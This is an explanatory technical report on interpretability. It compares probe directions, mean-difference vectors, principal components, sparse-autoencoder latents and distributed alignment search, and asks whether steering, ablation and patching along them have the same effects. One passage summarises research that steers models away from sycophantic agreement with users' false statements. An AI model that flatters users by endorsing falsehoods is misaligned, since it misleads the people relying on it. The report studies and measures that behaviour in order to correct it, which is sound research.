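# Whether interventions along probe directions, steering vectors and dictionary features have the same effects

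## How a concept is located in a network and how it is changed

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of this work is a search for concepts. For example, a language model that processes a film review presumably forms some internal record of whether the review is favourable, and a researcher may want to know where that record is, what form it takes and whether the model's answer depends on it. Most methods for finding such records produce a vector, a list of numbers that specifies a direction inside the network.

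Researchers can use a vector of this kind to detect the concept. They can also use it to edit the network's internal state while the network runs, either by pushing the state along the vector or by erasing whatever lies along it. Engineers make such edits to control behaviour, for example to get a chat model to refuse fewer requests. Scientists make them to test whether the network's record of the concept affects its output, because a record that has no influence on the output is poor evidence about how the network works. The methods fit their vectors to different goals, yet people often use a vector fitted for detection to control behaviour. An edit with one method's vector may not have the same effect as an edit with another's.

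### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which look up a starting vector for each token, called its embedding, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at each position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and the network converts the logits into probabilities.

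The vector that the network computes at one layer and one token position is an activation; call it h. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the account of these vectors that most later work takes for granted. A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives but adds to it. With h(ℓ) for the activation after layer ℓ,

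h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)))

where the attention term also depends on other token positions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll the formula: the activation after any layer equals the embedding plus everything that the layers up to that point have added. This running sum is the residual stream. Layers "read" from it by multiplying it by matrices of their own, and "write" to it by adding their results. The formula leaves out a normalisation step before each reading. For a fixed input that step amounts roughly to multiplication by a single number, though the number changes when somebody makes the vector longer.

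Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher who adds a vector at layer 14 is doing the same kind of thing as the layer itself, and later layers process the result like any other activation. The stream also has no preferred axes. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change any output. There is therefore no reason to expect a single entry of the vector, such as entry 212, to represent sentiment. If sentiment has a simple form, it is a direction, which is a weighted combination of many entries.

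### The linear representation hypothesis

The belief that concepts do take this form is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) connects its popularity to word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one gender vector linked both pairs. The survey counts 149 new papers that used the phrase in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

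In its strong version the hypothesis holds that networks represent every feature as a direction, so that an activation is approximately a weighted sum

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a feature's direction and each α is the feature's strength on the input at hand. The weak version claims this only for some features. There are counterexamples to the strong version: GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak version has the opposite trouble, since a defender can always reply that a failing concept was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. One case in their survey shows how much hangs on the exact concept. In a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers that had to tell black discs from white ones reached 62–75%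 accuracy. When the task was to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's, they reached 99%.

"Linear" also covers several properties. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates them: a simple classifier can read the concept from the activation, adding a vector to the activation changes the output, and the activation is a sum of concept directions. If the sum were exact, the directions were all perpendicular, and later layers used every one of them, the same vector could be used both to read a concept and to change it. But the directions are probably not all perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues treat as plausible but unproven for large language models, networks represent many more features than an activation has entries, and that many directions cannot all be perpendicular.

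Lee and colleagues make a related distinction between how a representation forms and how it is used. Recovering sentiment from h with a classifier shows something about how the input shaped h, but only an intervention can show whether later layers rely on that information.

### How each method gets a vector for sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, compared several of the methods on one concept, sentiment. They generated short film reviews from the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", filling the gaps with either two positive words or two negative ones. They then recorded the residual stream at the adjective. The activations from the positive reviews have mean μ₊, and those from the negative reviews have mean μ₋.

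The simplest vector runs from one average to the other. This is the mean difference:

m = μ₊ − μ₋

It ignores how widely the activations scatter within each class, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*.

A linear probe is a classifier that learns from the same labelled activations. In its most common form, logistic regression, it computes

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

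where w·h is the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b so that the probe gives the correct labels as high a probability as possible. The weight vector w is the probe direction. Tigges and colleagues rescaled it to length one.

Principal component analysis uses no labels. Its first principal component is the unit vector u along which the activations h vary most, meaning that u maximises the average of (u·(h − μ))², where μ is the mean of all the activations. This component is close to the sentiment direction only when sentiment is the main thing that varies, which a template that changes little else nearly guarantees. Some researchers instead compute the component from the differences between matched positive and negative examples. Since u and −u fit equally well, researchers need labelled examples to choose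 the sign, a step that the mean difference does not need, as *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) points out. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) says that such a component can be used as a classifier, by projecting activations onto it, and as a control, by adding or subtracting it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not start from any particular concept. It is a second network, which researchers train on a large sample of activations from one place in the model, and its task is to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. An encoder computes how strongly each dictionary entry is present,

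z = ReLU(E h + b)

where E is a matrix, b is now a vector of offsets and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

One entry of the dictionary is a latent. Latent j has an encoder direction (row j of E), which detects it, and a decoder direction dⱼ, which carries its contribution to the sum. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

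on average over the sample. The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second pushes most of the z values to zero, and λ sets the balance. Designers typically hold the decoder directions at length one, because training could otherwise dodge the penalty by shrinking every z and stretching every d. The penalty still has a cost, in that a latent can come out weakly active even when its feature is plainly present. Whatever the sum misses is the reconstruction error, ε = h − ĥ.

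Dictionaries vary widely in size. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents, of which five were active on average, on LLaVA-Next, a model that takes images and text. Templeton and colleagues (2026), in work from 2024, trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. To get a sentiment vector from such a dictionary, someone must then find the latent for sentiment, usually by ranking latents by how closely their activity follows the concept. There may be no good candidate. In a physics model described in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted the error in a particle's estimated angle with a score of 0.925 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but no single latent passed the validation tests for the same quantity.

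Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction or larger subspace in a network's activations. It searches for the one where replacing the activation component from one input with the component from another best produces a predicted change in the output.

### How an edit changes an activation

Additive steering adds a fixed multiple of a vector to the activation:

h′ = h + a v

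The experimenter chooses the strength a. Any vector used this way is a steering vector, however it was produced. The usual choice is the mean difference. Tigges and colleagues gave a model the opening of an enthusiastic film review and added increasingly large negative multiples of the sentiment direction. The continuations became steadily more negative and stayed largely coherent.

Directional ablation removes the component of the activation that lies along a direction. For v of length one,

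h′ = h − (v·h) v

After the edit, v·h′ is zero. Tigges and colleagues made this edit with their DAS directions at every token and every layer of Pythia-2.8b, an open language model. They tested it on real film reviews that the model had classified correctly, and accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Removing random directions instead changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, replaces part of the activation on one input with its value on another. Along a single direction of length one it is

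h′ = h + (v·s − v·h) v

where s is the activation at the same place on the second input, for instance the same review with "terrible" in place of "great". The edited activation takes its component along v from the second review and keeps everything else from the first. There is no strength to choose, and the inserted component has a size that the network itself produced on a real input.

With an SAE, the experimenter sets one latent to a chosen value c:

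h′ = h + (c − zⱼ) dⱼ

Setting c to zero switches the latent off. The formula starts from h rather than from the reconstruction ĥ, so the reconstruction error stays in place. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) defines interventions that also keep this error. Starting from ĥ would mix the effect of changing the latent with the effect of replacing h with an imperfect reconstruction, which can be large. When Rajaram and colleagues substituted unedited reconstructions at every token position in LLaVA-Next, the model's accuracy on question-answering benchmarks dropped to near chance.

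Each of these edits moves the activation along one vector, but by different amounts. For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), so that v·h = 2. Steering with a = 3 gives (3.8, 3.4), which raises the component along v to 5. Ablation gives (0.8, −0.6), with component 0. Interchange with an input whose component is −1 gives (0.2, −1.4). Steering with a = 3 moves every activation by 3 units, whereas the size of the move in ablation and interchange depends on the activation's component along v. Ablation and interchange therefore use v both to measure the activation and to move it, while an SAE edit measures along the encoder direction and moves along the decoder direction, which may differ.

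### One method's vector in another method's edit

These formulas apply to any vector, regardless of how it was found. One can steer with a probe direction, ablate a mean difference or interchange along a latent's decoder direction. In the rest of this report, interventions "transfer" between two methods if editing with one method's vector has the same effects as editing with the other's.

If sentiment is a single direction, methods that all look for it should find roughly the same vector. The results of Tigges and colleagues fit this expectation. They compared directions from the first layer of GPT-2 small by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The probe direction and the mean difference had a cosine of 0.99, the mean difference and the first principal component 0.95, and the mean difference and the DAS direction 0.87. No cosine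 with a random direction exceeded 0.03. They concluded that the vectors were "noisy approximations of the same singular direction".

Interventions along these directions may have different effects because each method optimises something different. A probe can use anything in the activation that correlates with the label, whether or not later layers respond to it. The mean difference includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples. The principal component captures variance, and an SAE balances accurate reconstruction against sparsity over a huge range of text. Only DAS fits its direction to the model's output. Guo and colleagues give a small example using Google's Gemma-2-9B and the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the latent that a discovery method had ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the one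 ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403 with an edit only a quarter of the size. They picked this case after the fact, so it shows that a latent's rank may not match its effect, but not how often this happens.

The effects that Tigges and colleagues measured varied more than the cosines between the directions. In Pythia-1.4b they interchanged activations along each direction and counted how often the predicted sentiment flipped, taking the best layer for each method. On template reviews the DAS direction flipped every prediction, the probe direction 86%, the mean difference 82% and the principal component 73%. DAS was trained on template reviews for this kind of edit, so its lead there is expected. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real film reviews, it flipped 53.5%, against 17.4% for the mean difference, 16.8% for the probe direction and 12.3% for the principal component.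 The cosines come from a smaller model, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly. But even at a cosine of 0.87 to the mean difference, a vector of length one has a perpendicular component of length 0.49, and later layers may respond to that component as well.

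## What it takes for two interventions to have the same effect

Two vectors can have the same effect in one kind of edit and different effects in another, even in a very simple network. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, so the output always equals x. The output doesn't depend on the first hidden value, although that value equals x. The second is zero on every input, but adding 1 to it would raise the output by 2. The third carries x to the output.

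Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the directions of the three hidden values. The table covers additive steering, ablation and patching applied to these directions and to two mixtures of them.

| Direction v | Can x be read from v·h? | Change in output after adding one unit of v | Output after ablating v at x = 5 | Output after patching v from x = 5 into x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | yes (v·h = x) | 0 | 5 | 1 |
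| e₂ | no (v·h = 0) | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| e₃ | yes (v·h = x) | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | yes (v·h = 1.41x) | 0.71 | 0 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | yes (v·h = 0.71x) | 1.41 | 0 | 5 |

Patching and ablation give identical results for e₃ and both mixtures, but adding one unit of each raises the output by 1, 0.71 and 1.41. Let r be the change in v·h when x rises by one, and let g be the change in the output from adding one unit of v. Steering depends only on g, while patching from x′ into x changes the output by (x′ − x)rg and ablation changes it by −xrg. The product rg is 1 for all three directions (1 × 1, 1.41 × 0.71 and 0.71 × 1.41). Patching therefore can't be used to tell a direction where v·h changes a lot with x but has a small effect per unit on the output from one where the reverse is true.

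For e₁, g is zero, and for e₂, r is zero. Ablation and patching do nothing in either case, so a researcher who relied on them would dismiss both directions. Yet e₂ is the strongest steering direction of the five, and it carries no information about x. (The strongest of all is (0, 2, 1)/√5, which points along the output weights and raises the output by 2.24.)

Interventions that give equal outputs can also leave the network in different internal states. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gives hidden values of (1, 0, 5) along e₃, (5, 0, 5) along (1, 0, 1)/√2 and (3, 2, 1) along (1, 1, 0)/√2. Only (5, 0, 5) is a state that some input produces. If the network had a second output that copied h₁, that output would be 1, 5 and 3, so the edits would no longer give equal outputs. Researchers disagree about whether the result for (1, 1, 0)/√2 is misleading, partly because a rotation of the hidden layer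 can swap the directions' roles.

### Grades of sameness

The weakest claim is that two edits produce the same change in the target behaviour when the experimenter chooses the strength of each. This is easy to satisfy in the three-unit network, where half a unit of e₂ or one unit of e₃ raises the output by one.

A stronger claim is that the interventions also have the same side effects. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered two models, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with vectors meant to stop them from agreeing with users' false statements. They tested the vectors on 64 science facts, once with a user who had the fact wrong and once with a user who had it right. The vectors improved the scores when the user was wrong, in both models and under both scoring methods. In three of these four combinations, they also lowered the scores when the user was right, which suggests that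 they mostly made the model contradict people. Testing only with users who were wrong would not distinguish a vector that makes the model more accurate from one that makes it contradict users.

No list of side effects is complete, however. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose steering strengths for seven behaviours in four chat models so that accuracy on three general benchmarks fell by no more than a set limit. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings both kept the behavioural gain and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did. Some settings that passed still damaged abilities that the benchmarks do not cover.

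Two edits may also agree at one strength and differ at others, so one can require them to have the same effect at every strength, that is, the same dose-response curve. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared a single vector's effect in ordinary chat with its effect when the model worked as a tool-using agent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect was 0.067 at one strength and 1.108 at another. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the ratio was below 1 at some strengths and above 1 at others, so whether the agent setting seemed to weaken or amplify steering depended on the strength. Pinto instead compares the strengths at which the two curves reach their midpoints. In Gemma-3-12B, the agent reached half of the maximum effect at 62% of the strength needed in chat. But this comparison works only if the curves keep rising, and in one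 OLMo-2-7B experiment the agent's response climbed to 0.995 at strength 30 and dropped to about zero at strength 43, after the model's text had become incoherent.

The same applies when the vectors differ. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares vectors for critical personas with a mean-difference vector built specifically for sycophancy. On a Qwen model, the two curves converge at strengths of about 200, and some of the edits degrade the output at 500.

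A target behaviour is only one summary of what a model might write next. Two edits have the same output distribution if they give every possible next token the same probability. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i))

which is zero only when p and q are identical. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) derives its value for two steering vectors u and v that are close together:

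KL ≈ ½ (u − v)ᵀ F (u − v)

F is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to a small move in each direction. The proof assumes that the logits depend linearly on the steering vector through a matrix W, so F = Wᵀ(diag(π) − ππᵀ)W, where π is the list of next-token probabilities under v. How much the effects of u and v differ therefore depends on how sensitive the output is along u − v, which a cosine does not measure. Consistent with this, Raj found that the cosine between vectors for two behaviours only modestly predicted how much steering one behaviour changed the other.

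Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give the strictest version of this standard, calling two vectors observationally equivalent if the network's outputs match for every input and every strength. Two edits that meet it could still work through different attention heads and MLPs, so researchers also look for the later components that carry each edit's effect. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, did this for refusal vectors from three methods. The vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the sets of connections that carried their effects overlapped by about 90% or more. The connections found with one vector also carried most of another's effect, while random sets twice as large carried less than 10%.

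Two edits can match on all of these comparisons on the test data and differ elsewhere, so the most demanding claim is that they also have the same effect on new kinds of input. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measures steering effects on questions with labelled answers and subtracts the effects of random vectors of the same length. The standardised effect averaged 4.94 with the original answer labels and zero with the labels reversed. Two other answer formats gave 5.49 and 4.71. A second vector that depended less on the labelling could match this one in the other three formats and differ sharply from it when the labels are reversed.

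### Matching the dose

The steering column of the table compares vectors of equal length, which is also the most common control in language models. The trouble is that two vectors of equal length can disrupt a model's output by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore match the disruption. They measure κ, the average KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without steering, on neutral prompts that have nothing to do with the behaviour. For a small edit of strength c along v,

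κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

The behaviour score s changes by about c(v·∇s), where ∇s is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Solving the first formula for c and substituting gives

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

When κ is fixed, vectors differ only in how much they change the behaviour for a given amount of general disruption. Fixing length still lets vᵀFv vary, so a vector that points in a sensitive direction causes more disruption than others of the same length. The researchers tuned each strength until κ was between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at behaviour scores.

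Sadeghi and Becker use the same kind of budget in their steering experiments. They estimate each vector's effect at a fixed divergence by interpolating in the square root of the divergence, which makes sense because divergence grows roughly with the square of the strength. They also warn that equal disruption on neutral text does not guarantee equal disruption on the task.

Raw length is an even worse guide to a vector's effect when comparing models or layers. In Sadeghi and Becker's data, the average within-class variance of an activation entry was about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. Raj adjusts for this by dividing the added vector's length by the average activation length at that layer. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how well steering worked and the size of the gap between the two sets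 of examples.

Experimenters also need to know what an arbitrary vector would do at the same dose. Luo and colleagues compared a mean difference for resisting sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with 960 random directions, all at the same κ. They drew a third uniformly from all directions and a third from the eight-dimensional subspace in which activations vary most. For the remaining third, they recomputed the mean difference after swapping the positive and negative examples in randomly chosen pairs.

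The uniform directions were nearly perpendicular to the real vector, yet on average they produced 26.5% of its effect. Directions with a cosine of about 0.30 with the real vector produced 73%, and those with a cosine of about 0.49 produced 85%. No uniform direction had a larger effect than the real vector, but four of the 320 directions built from swapped pairs did, and all four had cosines above 0.80 with it. Swapping preserves much of the original direction because the individual pair differences have a large component along it.

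These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and the researchers observed the cosines rather than setting them. Still, if a vector at a cosine of 0.30 can have nearly three quarters of the effect, then finding that two methods' vectors both have larger effects than random vectors is weak evidence that they share a direction.

The layer and token position matter too. Cheng and colleagues took their best mean difference from the last token position at layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B, but from the eighth-last position at layer 20 in Qwen 3 8B. They trained the competing vectors at the layer chosen for the mean difference. This keeps the vectors in the same space, but may disadvantage a method that works better at another layer. Tigges and colleagues gave each method its best layer in their sentiment comparison. This compares the methods more fairly, but the differences then reflect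 the layers as well as the vectors. In both designs, researchers should choose the layer and strength on data that they do not use for the final test. Raj did this and found a rank correlation of 0.945 between effects on the selection data and effects on fresh data.

### Small differences between weak effects

Two interventions can differ only slightly in their measured effects without being equivalent. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared mean differences with first principal components for five traits, including formality and sentiment, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They scored the generated text with classifiers and computed Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, taking values below 0.2 as a sign of equivalence. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54 and d was 0.19. They describe this result as equivalent effects from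 vectors that point in nearly opposite directions.

A cosine of −0.54 is an angle of about 123 degrees, so "nearly opposite" is too strong. More importantly, two vectors that barely affect sentiment will also differ by very little. If one vector moved sentiment by 0.19 standard deviations and the other did nothing, d would still be 0.19. The result supports equivalence only if each vector changed sentiment by much more than 0.19 compared with no steering. The same paper reports average d values of 0.12 and 0.13 after adding random perpendicular vectors of length one to the mean difference. This is a weak test if the mean difference is long, since a small addition to a long vector should change little.

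Significance tests have a similar weakness. Luo and colleagues first used 100 random directions of each kind. After correction for three comparisons, the smallest possible p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03, so no vector could have met their threshold of 0.01, however strong its effect. They raised the number of directions to 320, and they state that failing such a test does not show that a vector is equivalent to a random one.

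To show equivalence, researchers have to choose in advance the largest difference they would call negligible, then find that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Luo and colleagues use a one-sided version of this test for side effects, accepting that steering preserved the scores with correct users only if the 99% lower bound on the change is above −0.10. Two steering vectors would have to pass such a test against each other, and each would also need a clear effect of its own.

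### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

One can also judge an edit by the activation it produces. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) did this with BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". The researchers edited the activation at the blank to change the subject's number, for example from singular to plural. They trained one set of probes to make the edits and a second set, on separate data, to check them.

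Let P* be the result they wanted, such as probability 1 for plural, and let P̂ be the checking probe's probabilities after the edit. The distance δ between them is half the sum of the absolute differences. Completeness is

C = 1 − δ(P̂, P*)

For edits that erase the property, P* is an even split between its k values, and the formula becomes 1 − (k/(k − 1))δ so that the scale still runs from 0 to 1. Selectivity concerns a property that should stay the same, here the number of "keys":

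S = 1 − δ(P_after, P_before)/m

where m is the largest change possible. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, R = 2CS/(C + S). An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity and zero completeness. Its ordinary average would be 0.5, but its reliability is 0.

The researchers tested six methods. At BERT's last layer, with each method at its best setting, they found:

| Method | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
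|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Push the activation across the boundaries of linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erase the directions of successive linear probes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
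| RLACE | Erase a subspace chosen to defeat linear probes | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP used the same linear probes, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.46 comes from the edit, not the directions. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure does badly because every subject in an English sentence has grammatical number, so the erased activation is unlike anything in the checking probes' training data. The ranking also changed with depth, with the gradient methods most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. More reliable edits generally did more damage to BERT's choice of verb, which was correct 98.6% of the time before any edit.

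A probe used to check an intervention, like any probe, may read something that later layers do not use. In the three-unit network, ablating e₃ at x = 5 sets the output to zero, but a probe on h₁ still gives 5. Patching along e₁ completely changes that probe's reading but not the output.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same three measures to newer models and to HDMI, a method that needs no probe to make the edit. HDMI moves the activation to raise the logit of the desired word relative to the original one. At the last layer, the direction is the difference between the two words' rows in the output matrix. On subject–verb agreement in Llama-3-8B, HDMI had a reliability of 0.87, against 0.77 for AlterRep, 0.47 for PGD and 0.42 for FGSM. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, HDMI scored 0.89 and AlterRep 0.49.

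HDMI did not score highest on every test. In one set of grammar tests on Llama, its selectivity was 0.47 and its reliability 0.63, while FGSM, the weakest method on agreement, reached 0.96. Editing the last layer along the difference between two words' output rows favours the desired word by construction, so a changed verb is not evidence that the network represents number along that direction. Each selectivity score covers only one other property, which in the grammar tests was the type of the most recent preposition. An edit could therefore score well and still change much else that would show up in the divergence on neutral text.

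## Why the direction that reads a concept differs from the one that changes it

A probe direction and a mean difference computed from the same labelled activations can be very different vectors, because a good classifier has to cancel out whatever else varies in the data. Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, when they trained classifiers on brain recordings from many sensors and took a large weight on a sensor as a sign that it had picked up the mental process under study. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed why this inference can fail. If one sensor records the signal of interest plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat, subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly. The best classifier therefore has weights (1,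 −1) even though the second sensor contains no trace of the signal, so a surgeon who used such weights to choose where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a filter. A pattern is the vector of how strongly the signal appears in each channel, here (1, 0). A probe direction is a filter, and the mean difference is the matching pattern.

### How a classifier cancels noise

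Suppose that the activations in each class follow a normal distribution, with means μ₊ and μ₋ and the same covariance matrix S, whose entries record how much each pair of activation entries varies together within a class. The best classifier compares how likely an activation h is under each class:

log p(h | positive) − log p(h | negative)
= −½(h − μ₊)ᵀS⁻¹(h − μ₊) + ½(h − μ₋)ᵀS⁻¹(h − μ₋)
= (S⁻¹m)·h + constant

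where m is the mean difference. The terms that are quadratic in h cancel because both classes have the same S. What remains has the form of logistic regression, with the probe direction

w = S⁻¹m

Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which activations vary less within a class.

One can also go back from the filter to the pattern. If p is the share of positive examples, the covariance of all the activations together is Σ = S + p(1 − p)mmᵀ. Sadeghi and Becker multiply this matrix by the probe direction:

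Σw = (1 + p(1 − p) mᵀS⁻¹m) m

The bracket is a single number, so Σw points along m. Haufe and colleagues prove more generally that, for any filter with one output, the pattern is proportional to Σw, which lists the covariance of each activation entry with that output. But if a classifier relies on something other than the concept, Σw shows where that other thing appears in the activations.

The formula w = S⁻¹m describes an ideal probe, but the estimated S has no inverse when there are fewer examples than entries in an activation, which can have thousands. Sadeghi and Becker therefore use (S + λI)⁻¹m, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. A very large λ gives the mean difference, and smaller values adjust more for the covariance. A trained logistic-regression probe may find yet another direction. If it can separate the training examples perfectly and has almost no penalty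 on large weights, it approaches the direction that leaves the widest margin between the classes.

### A two-coordinate example

Let the concept y be 1 or −1, let n be a nuisance that varies independently of y with variance 1, and let the activation be

h = (y + 3n, n)

plus slight independent noise of variance 0.01 in each coordinate. The mean difference is (2, 0), because n averages zero in both classes. The within-class covariance has 9.01 and 1.01 on its diagonal and 3 elsewhere, so S⁻¹m is proportional to (1.01, −3). Up to rounding, the best probe computes h₁ − 3h₂, which removes n and leaves y. It labels 99.9% of examples correctly, while a classifier that reads along the mean difference gets 63%. The cosine between the two directions is only 0.32.

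Now suppose that someone wants to turn a negative example into a positive one by raising the probe's score by 2. Along the mean difference this takes an edit of (2, 0), and along the probe direction an edit of (0.2, −0.6). Nine tenths of the rise in score from the probe edit comes from the second coordinate, which contains nothing about y. What the edit does to the output depends on how later layers use the activation:

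| Quantity that a later layer computes | Change after adding (2, 0) | Change after adding (0.2, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| The concept, as h₁ − 3h₂ | +2 | +2 |
| The concept, as h₁ alone | +2 | +0.2 |
| The nuisance, as h₂ | 0 | −0.6 |

If the network cancels the nuisance in the same way as the probe, the probe edit changes the concept fully and disturbs n as a side effect. It is also efficient, with 3.2 times the effect of the mean difference per unit of length. If the network reads only the first coordinate, the probe edit hardly changes the concept, and its effect per unit of length is 0.32 times that of the mean difference. The algebra explains why the two vectors differ, but which one steers better is a fact about the later layers. (In the language models that Sadeghi and Becker measured, steering favoured directions nearer the mean difference, as the next section describes.)

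The gap between the probe and the mean difference shrinks as the independent noise grows, because subtracting three times the second coordinate also adds three times its noise. With a noise variance of 1, the best probe is (2, −3) and its cosine with the mean difference is 0.55. With a variance of 9, the probe is (10, −3) and the cosine is 0.96. Adding λI to S has the same effect as extra noise, so a heavily regularised probe resembles the mean difference even where an unregularised one would not. The gap also disappears when there is no nuisance to cancel. The template reviews used by Tigges and colleagues varied in little besides sentiment, which may be why their probe direction and mean difference nearly coincided.

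A poorly balanced dataset can contaminate a mean-difference steering vector much more than it contaminates a probe. Suppose that n is one unit higher on average in the positive examples. The mean difference becomes (5, 1), and steering along it raises n by one unit for every two units of y. The best probe barely changes, from about (1, −3) to (1, −2.9), because it still separates y from n.

### Features that overlap

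The same gap appears without any statistics if one thinks of the activation as a sum of feature vectors. In the example,

h = y v₁ + n v₂, with v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (3, 1)

Changing y while leaving n alone requires adding a multiple of v₁. Reading y without interference from n requires a different vector, w₁ = (1, −3), which is the only one with w₁·v₁ = 1 and w₁·v₂ = 0. The vector that reads n is w₂ = (0, 1), and w₁ and w₂ form the dual basis of v₁ and v₂. In general, if the feature vectors are the columns of an invertible matrix V, the reading vectors are the columns of (V⁻¹)ᵀ. Haufe and colleagues give the same relation between filters and patterns for data with as many signals as channels.

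No other vector of the same length has a larger dot product with v₁ than v₁ itself, but v₁ isn't necessarily the best vector for reading its feature, because its dot product with h can include contributions from other features. Here v₁·h is y + 3n, where the 3n comes from v₂. To avoid this interference, a reading vector has to be perpendicular to every other feature's vector, and v₁ may not be. Under superposition, with more features than dimensions, usually no vector meets this condition. Every reading then includes some interference, and the best compromise depends on which features tend to occur together.

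Once reading and writing need different vectors, an edit should use both. The edit

h′ = h + (c − w₁·h) v₁

sets y to exactly c and leaves n unchanged. An SAE edit has this form, although training need not make the encoder and decoder directions a dual pair. Directional ablation and interchange interventions, which use a single vector, edit cleanly only when w₁ and v₁ are parallel.

This assumes that later layers also read n cleanly, with w₂. Suppose they instead compute v₂·h, which equals 3y + 10n. Adding v₁ raises this quantity by 3, and only multiples of the probe direction, (1, −3), leave it unchanged. So which vector changes a concept without side effects depends on the network's reading vectors, which the feature vectors alone do not determine.

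Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that the distinction holds beyond the example. If an invertible matrix A changes the coordinates so that every activation h becomes Ah, a displacement v becomes Av, but a probe w has to become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same readings. They prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule for converting probes into displacements is consistent with every such change, except the useless one that turns every probe into zero.

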